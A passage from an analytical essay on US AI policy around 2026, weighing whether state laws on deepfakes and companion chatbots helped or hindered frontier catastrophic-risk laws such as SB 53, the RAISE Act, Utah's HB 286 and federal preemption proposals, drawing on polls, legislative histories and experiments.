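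People's views on data centres and AI are connected, though. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who think AI does more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who think it will help society were more open to one. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the AI safety campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, explained the vote to Nazzaro and Frazin by saying that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and of rising energy prices.

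Olson's theory fits the campaign against data centres very well. People who live next to a planned data centre know it, and so do their neighbours. In Trenton, a small Ohio city, residents collected signatures for a ban on large data centres, and 80% of voters approved it. Utah's Senate president lost his primary after championing an enormous AI campus. Across the country, voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict such projects. Analysts expect some projects to move to other states, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. That would satisfy the neighbours but have no effect on what the models can do.

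Polls that ask about AI directly find a great deal of concern about control. In Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll separated the dangers more clearly, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*:

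| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of the country sees a high risk of extinction, which is a large share, and hacking, which had just been in the news, ranked first among the dangers. But it is easy to tell a pollster that something is important, and these questions don't measure what people would give up for it. Legislators pay more attention to an issue that can lose them an election, and the issue of data centres has now done that.

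On November 9, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. The bill would also change federal permitting, so senators had other reasons to support it. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act had received a floor vote by then.

Concern about bills and jobs can still help frontier law indirectly. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause in AI development. Voters who chose him because they were worried about water or electricity also elected a supporter of much broader rules. But they may not notice if he makes no progress on the pause, as long as he stops the data centres.

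### Who can stand in for victims

Near misses can help get a law passed even without identifiable victims, especially when they frighten people who live nearby. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Official studies attributed no deaths to it, but well over 100,000 people left their homes. The following year Congress tightened the requirements for emergency planning around nuclear plants. The Hugging Face breach frightened far fewer people, because most Americans had no connection to the company.

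Businesses that AI agents might attack are a more promising group. A bank or hospital chain has much more at stake than an individual citizen, and it already employs lobbyists. If more companies suffer break-ins, the politics of loss of control could come to resemble an ordinary fight between industries, where both sides are concentrated enough to organise. In an early sign of interest, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

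Employees of AI companies know the most about such risks. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to punish people who raise concerns about risk. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and that much of what worried them wasn't illegal. Like bereaved parents, they were identifiable people who could speak about a danger and were willing to make sacrifices that others would avoid. SB 53 now gives some protection to staff who report catastrophic risks. In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been with a House committee since May 2025 and, according to Broadband Breakfast, the committee has not yet met to amend and vote on it. Insiders can tell legislators what to worry about, but 13 of them are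 too few to threaten a legislator's re-election.

Security agencies have more influence, and the pathogen controls show that they can sometimes get a law passed before anyone dies. They will probably help most with biological uplift, because their job is to find people who want to do harm and the public will blame them if they miss one. They have less reason to press for rules on loss of control, where the danger is an American company's mistake, and some of them may want the most capable hacking models for their own use. Officials who can already take a model off the market through export controls, as the Commerce Department did in June, may see little need to ask Congress for a safety law.

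## Whether narrow laws have helped or hindered frontier laws so far

Only California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws. Since 2024, states have also passed hundreds of other AI laws, many of them about harms already visible. There are some signs that these narrow laws helped broader ones pass, and some that they were passed instead of broader ones. The clearest pattern is that the White House and its allies have tried to stop state frontier laws while promising to leave laws protecting children alone.

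### How few laws address catastrophe

MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, counted 99 AI laws enacted in 2024 and 144 in 2025 (*2025 State of State AI Policy*). The table sorts the 2025 laws by what they do.

| Kind of law, 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 | 47% |
| Puts duties on private developers or users of AI | 28 | 19% |
| Creates no duties, such as a law setting up a study group | 27 | 19% |
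| Governs only the state's own use of AI | 22 | 15% |

Only two of the 144, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are frontier laws. There were none in 2024, the year Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

The best count for 2026 comes from New York University's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), which lists 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics counted 107 for 2024. The total is 375 laws in two and a half years, including two frontier laws. Illinois added a third in July, so frontier laws are still less than 1% of the total.

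That percentage depends heavily on what counts as an AI law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists only 27 state laws for 2023 to 2025, because it leaves out laws that don't affect private companies that develop or use AI. The same two frontier laws make up 7% of that list.

A small number of frontier laws doesn't prove that narrow laws crowded them out, because so few companies build frontier models that two or three large states can regulate nearly all of them. OpenAI made this point when it endorsed the Illinois bill, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* by Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups. OpenAI called this a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. Deepfake laws don't work that way, because a prosecutor in Ohio can't charge someone under a California statute.

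The change between 2025 and 2026 is more suggestive. Of the 2025 bills covered in Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), 3.8% concerned chatbots and 2.9% concerned frontier or foundation models, so the two subjects got similar attention from legislators. In 2026, Babwah Brennen counted more than 100 companion chatbot bills introduced and 14 enacted by July, while only a handful of states considered frontier bills. Leicht's theory would predict this gap. But it could also reflect the growing attention to lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, or President Trump's December 2025 threat against states over their AI laws, which made an exception for child safety.

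### The order of events in three states

| State | Narrow laws that came first | Frontier law | Narrow laws that came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Deepfakes and digital replicas, September 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 | SB 243, October 2025; Adam's Law, September 2026 |
| New York | Companion chatbots, May 2025 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | "Unsafe" chatbot features for minors, October 2026 |
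| Illinois | AI therapy, August 2025 | SB 315, July 2026 | No companion chatbot law by September 2026 |

PYMNTS's *States Lead AI Regulation Push as US Policy Interests Shift* reports that California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in the same month that he signed bills on deepfakes and digital replicas (AI copies of a performer's voice or appearance). He objected to SB 1047 mainly because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. His veto message also mentioned the Legislature's other AI bills, which is a slight sign that he may have been offering narrow laws in place of a frontier law. If the narrow laws did take SB 1047's place, they did so for only a year, until he signed SB 53, a much weaker frontier law than SB 1047.

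SB 243 can't have helped SB 53 by setting a precedent, because Newsom signed SB 53 first, on September 29, 2025, and SB 243 two weeks later, according to Steptoe's *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The Legislature passed both bills in the same session, so it evidently had time for both.

Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243, but the Assembly's privacy committee examined both bills. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also wrote AB 1064, the stronger child-safety bill that Newsom vetoed on the day he signed SB 243. Such a committee could easily apply what it learns about one subject to the other, but this one's experience with frontier law came first, because it had worked on SB 1047 a year before SB 243 reached it.

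New York comes closest to the order that Tegmark recommends. Legislators put a companion chatbot law into the state budget in May 2025 and passed the RAISE Act a month later. But the chatbot law didn't take effect until November, so nobody could have learned much from it before the RAISE Act passed. The RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, had written a 2024 law against addictive social media feeds for children. As with Fiefia in Utah, the link is earlier work on social media, and an interest in technology could explain both laws.

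A state can pass a frontier law without first regulating companion chatbots, as Illinois did. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the state's frontier law, SB 315, in July 2026, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* reports. Illinois had restricted AI therapy a year earlier, but *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) doesn't include it among the twelve states with companion chatbot laws.

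### Which laws copied which

Legislators have copied a good deal of text, mostly between laws of the same kind. The Illinois frontier law follows those of California and New York and adds yearly outside audits from 2028. Chatbot bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely follow SB 243, and bills in at least ten states share similar language, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). The frontier laws' main terms, such as "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", don't come from SB 243 or the deepfake laws.

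If ideas passed between the two kinds of law, they may have gone from frontier law to chatbot law. In 2024, SB 1047 contained versions of both the risk assessment and the audit that Adam's Law now requires. But governments also require risk assessments and audits in many other industries, so these requirements didn't necessarily come from SB 1047.

Companies have helped spread the chatbot rules. In Colorado, a nonprofit called Healthier Colorado helped write House Bill 26-1263, and an anonymous source told NPR that the nonprofit had worked with Google on the bill. A Republican legislator, also anonymous, said a Google lobbyist had been "shopping" a chatbot bill and had asked the legislator to sponsor it. The final law exempts twelve categories of chatbot. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tougher technology laws, thinks the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot could argue that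 their chatbots are exempt as tools designed for developers or researchers.

Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after talking to Character.AI chatbots, contacted legislators about a safety law. Sean Camacho, one of the bill's sponsors, told her she could give input, but she says his office then went silent for weeks and introduced the bill without hearing from her. She objects that it contains "no duty of care". Camacho defends the bill's exemptions as necessary for ordinary commercial uses of AI, such as insurance or search engines.

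This is decent evidence for one part of Leicht's argument, that companies will support narrow rules they find acceptable. It doesn't show that Colorado would otherwise have passed a frontier law. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill, after opposing similar bills elsewhere, also suggests that companies will accept a frontier law if it is mild enough.

In the same session, Colorado did weaken a broad law, its 2024 statute on discrimination by AI systems. Babwah Brennen describes 2026 as a year of "near total collapse" for broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. But Colorado's legislators had delayed that statute over complaints about its cost well before they took up the chatbot bill.

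Connecticut passed a protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers in 2026, in the same session as its chatbot rules. It did not require risk assessments, incident reports or audits.

### A bill that joined the two

Utah's HB 286 is the most direct attempt so far to use concern for children to pass a frontier law. It would have required the largest frontier developers, those earning at least $500 million a year, to publish a public safety plan. Developers would also have had to publish a child protection plan if they had a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill would have given developers 15 days to report safety incidents to a state office and given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast.

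Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor, developed the bill with AI experts and child-safety groups, according to his announcement in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. On the House floor, he argued for it by telling the story of an identifiable victim, a teenager named Adam who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. "This was preventable", he said, blaming the developer for rushing its product out and ignoring its own safety protocols (Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026)). This is an example of preparation within a single bill, because he used a child's death to argue for duties that would also have covered public safety.

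A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. Then, on February 12, 2026, the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo gave no legal reason and named no provision. Administration officials had already been urging Fiefia to drop the bill and telling him that no changes would help, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*.

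The bill is much more likely to have failed in the House than in the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast says it failed in the Senate. Utah Public Radio reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside, and that the House never took a final vote. News From The States, writing during the session, also reported that the bill was waiting on the House floor. The confusion may have arisen because the White House addressed its objection to the Senate majority leader. According to Keith, Fiefia later said he had withdrawn the bill.

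While Utah's HB 286 stalled, a Companion Chatbot Safety Act passed the House and went on to the Senate, and two bills on nonconsensual deepfakes also advanced. There is little evidence that legislators advanced the narrow bills as a substitute for the broad one. HB 286 had been moving well until the White House stepped in, and none of these reports mentions a legislator saying that the chatbot bill made it unnecessary. The chatbot bill also doesn't seem to have become law, since Utah isn't on the list that Tobey and colleagues published in September.

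Adding child protection didn't save the bill, but it made opposing it more awkward for the White House. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) accused the administration of breaking a promise not to use its new powers against child-safety rules. The advocacy group Parents RISE! called the bill the "bare minimum" and criticised officials in Washington for trying to kill it. So at least one parents' group defended a bill that went well beyond protecting children, though this doesn't clearly show that such groups would support a bill without child protections.

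Fiefia defied the president and still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the legislation back in the coming session.

### Children's laws as the exception to preemption

In a fight over preemption, politicians have to decide which state laws they are willing to lose. Their choices should show whether narrow laws protect broader ones or whether one kind is traded for the other. The table lists the main federal proposals since 2025.

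| Proposal | State frontier laws | State laws protecting children |
|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, July 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Largely blocked too |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Open to federal lawsuits and loss of funds | The White House would not propose preempting them |
| Senator Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Displaced only where they conflict with the federal law | The same; adds federal online safety rules for minors |
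| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | "Federalized" for three years | Kept, if they govern how people use AI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Kept |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | Presumably kept |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Republicans tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn, but failed again. Public Citizen, a consumer group, responded to the second attempt by saying that an alliance including "parents rights groups" and "child online protection groups" had already rejected the idea, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

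Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The order also told officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety or data centres.

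The exception for children limited only what officials could put in their proposed federal law, and placed no similar limit on the task force. Child-safety rules then did little to protect HB 286.

Even so, the order may have influenced which laws states passed. Babwah Brennen found that their 2026 laws shifted towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. He thinks the order may have reduced the pressure on states in the first two areas, though both would probably have attracted attention anyway. If he is right about the order's influence, it helped cause both the growth of chatbot law and the shortage of frontier law, and neither needs to have caused the other.

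By March 2026, Republican leaders in the House were hoping to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Critics of narrow laws fear almost exactly this trade. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft paired the Kids Online Safety Act with narrower preemption, which would have displaced state laws only where they conflicted with the draft, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

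The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let them keep laws on deployment and use. States would also have kept their bans on child sexual abuse material, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have faced federal safety frameworks and outside audits every six months.

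Some children's laws are hard to place on one side of that line. SB 243's suicide protocol plainly concerns a chatbot in use, but a company could argue that Adam's Law regulates development because it requires an assessment before release. In June, Fiefia and 202 other state legislators warned Congress that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court.

The draft also led people who worry about catastrophe to defend children's laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed preemption, partly because states had done "far more" on child safety and consumer protection (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Narrow laws helped his side by giving it something popular to defend. But the draft did not preempt most of those laws, which weakened his argument.

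Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into smaller bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that Section 9(b) of that bill would bar states from adding their own rules on how developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. A separate clause would preserve state rules that protect minors.

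Under the July text, Utah could probably require HB 286's child protection plan but not its public safety plan. This is the best evidence for substitution in the legislative record, because the July text would protect narrow state laws while blocking broader ones. But it would also replace the broader state laws with a federal frontier law that is stronger in some respects. As drafted, it would require companies to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 doesn't. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk might reasonably accept that exchange.

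Child-safety groups have shown little sign so far of dropping their opposition to preemption, though a savings clause could persuade some of them to stay out of the next fight over it.

### The case for leaving catastrophe to Congress

Someone can support preemption and still want AI regulated. Trahan's office argued that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", and would have let state attorneys general help enforce them. State borders won't stop an epidemic or a cyberattack, and a federal agency can use classified intelligence that Utah doesn't have. Obernolte and his co-sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

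Fiefia accepts much of this. According to Keith, Fiefia said at a panel in December that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That is a considerable concession from someone who wrote a state frontier bill. He still opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and he wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year.

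The argument for federal law is convincing about who should eventually regulate frontier AI, but much less convincing about what states should do in the meantime. If Congress blocked state frontier laws and its own law was weak, or expired after three years as the June draft would have, nobody could fill the gap until Congress acted again. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

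On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would make the FRONTIER Act a floor, letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. A later HB 286 could therefore remain fully in force if it was strict enough. She hasn't released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

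If the outline becomes law, the trade that critics feared will not have happened, but it would be hard to say what prevented it. Trahan published the outline a little over two weeks after Democrats won both chambers and four months after the Hugging Face breach. State chatbot laws may have helped preserve the idea that states can regulate AI, but the election gave her a way to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes.

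### Two experiments on attention

Legislative history can't show what would have happened to public concern without the narrow laws, so experiments are useful here. For *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, and then asked what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more.

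This is good evidence against a simple version of Gebru's complaint. It is weaker evidence against Leicht's opposite worry that action on a present harm reduces interest in larger ones. The participants also read headlines, and nobody told them that a legislature had already solved a problem. People can easily worry about two dangers at once, but legislative committees have limited time for hearings.

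In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found crowding out in climate policy. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, participants considered a carbon tax. Some could also consider a "nudge", a cheap measure such as enrolling households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Offering the nudge reduced support for the tax. The researchers think it gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. The effect disappeared when they made the tax seem less costly and disclosed how little the nudge would achieve.

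A chatbot law could work like that nudge if voters took it as a solution to AI in general. But a nudge and a carbon tax both reduce the same emissions, whereas a suicide protocol does nothing about pathogens, and many voters may see the difference. A carbon tax also costs the participants money, which gives them a reason to prefer the cheaper nudge, while most people wouldn't expect to pay for a frontier law that applies to five or ten companies. Crowding out is therefore probably weaker for AI than for carbon, though nobody seems to have tested this. Legislators who pass a chatbot law could still take an easy precaution suggested by the climate study and say plainly that the law doesn't address catastrophic risk.

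### What three frontier laws can show about cause

This table sorts the fifty states by whether they had a companion chatbot law in September 2026, based on the list from Tobey and colleagues.

| | Frontier law | No frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot law | 2 (California and New York) | 10 |
| No companion chatbot law | 1 (Illinois) | 37 |

States with chatbot laws are about six times as likely to have a frontier law, 17% against 3%. That looks like strong support for preparation until one allows for the tiny numbers. If someone scattered three frontier laws over the fifty states at random, the chance that at least two would land in the twelve chatbot states is

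(66 × 38 + 220) / 19,600 ≈ 0.14,

or about one in seven. (There are 19,600 ways to choose three states. In 66 × 38 of them exactly two are chatbot states, and in 220 all three are.) California also passed its frontier law before its chatbot law, so only New York fits the theory in the right order.

Party control better distinguishes the states with frontier laws from the others. Democrats controlled the governorship and legislature in all three frontier states. Chatbot and similar laws had broader support, passing in 2026 in eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. A Democratic governor also has less reason to back down when a Republican White House calls a bill unfixable. All three frontier states also have large economies, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid their rules by leaving.

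Three states are still enough to disprove sweeping claims. Illinois shows that a state can pass a frontier law without a companion chatbot law, and New York shows that having a chatbot law doesn't prevent a frontier law. But three states are too few to show whether a chatbot law makes a frontier law slightly more or less likely, which is what Tegmark and Leicht disagree about. Even if chatbot laws doubled a state's chances of passing a frontier law, from 4% to 8%, the expected number of frontier laws among the twelve chatbot states would rise only from about half a law to about one.
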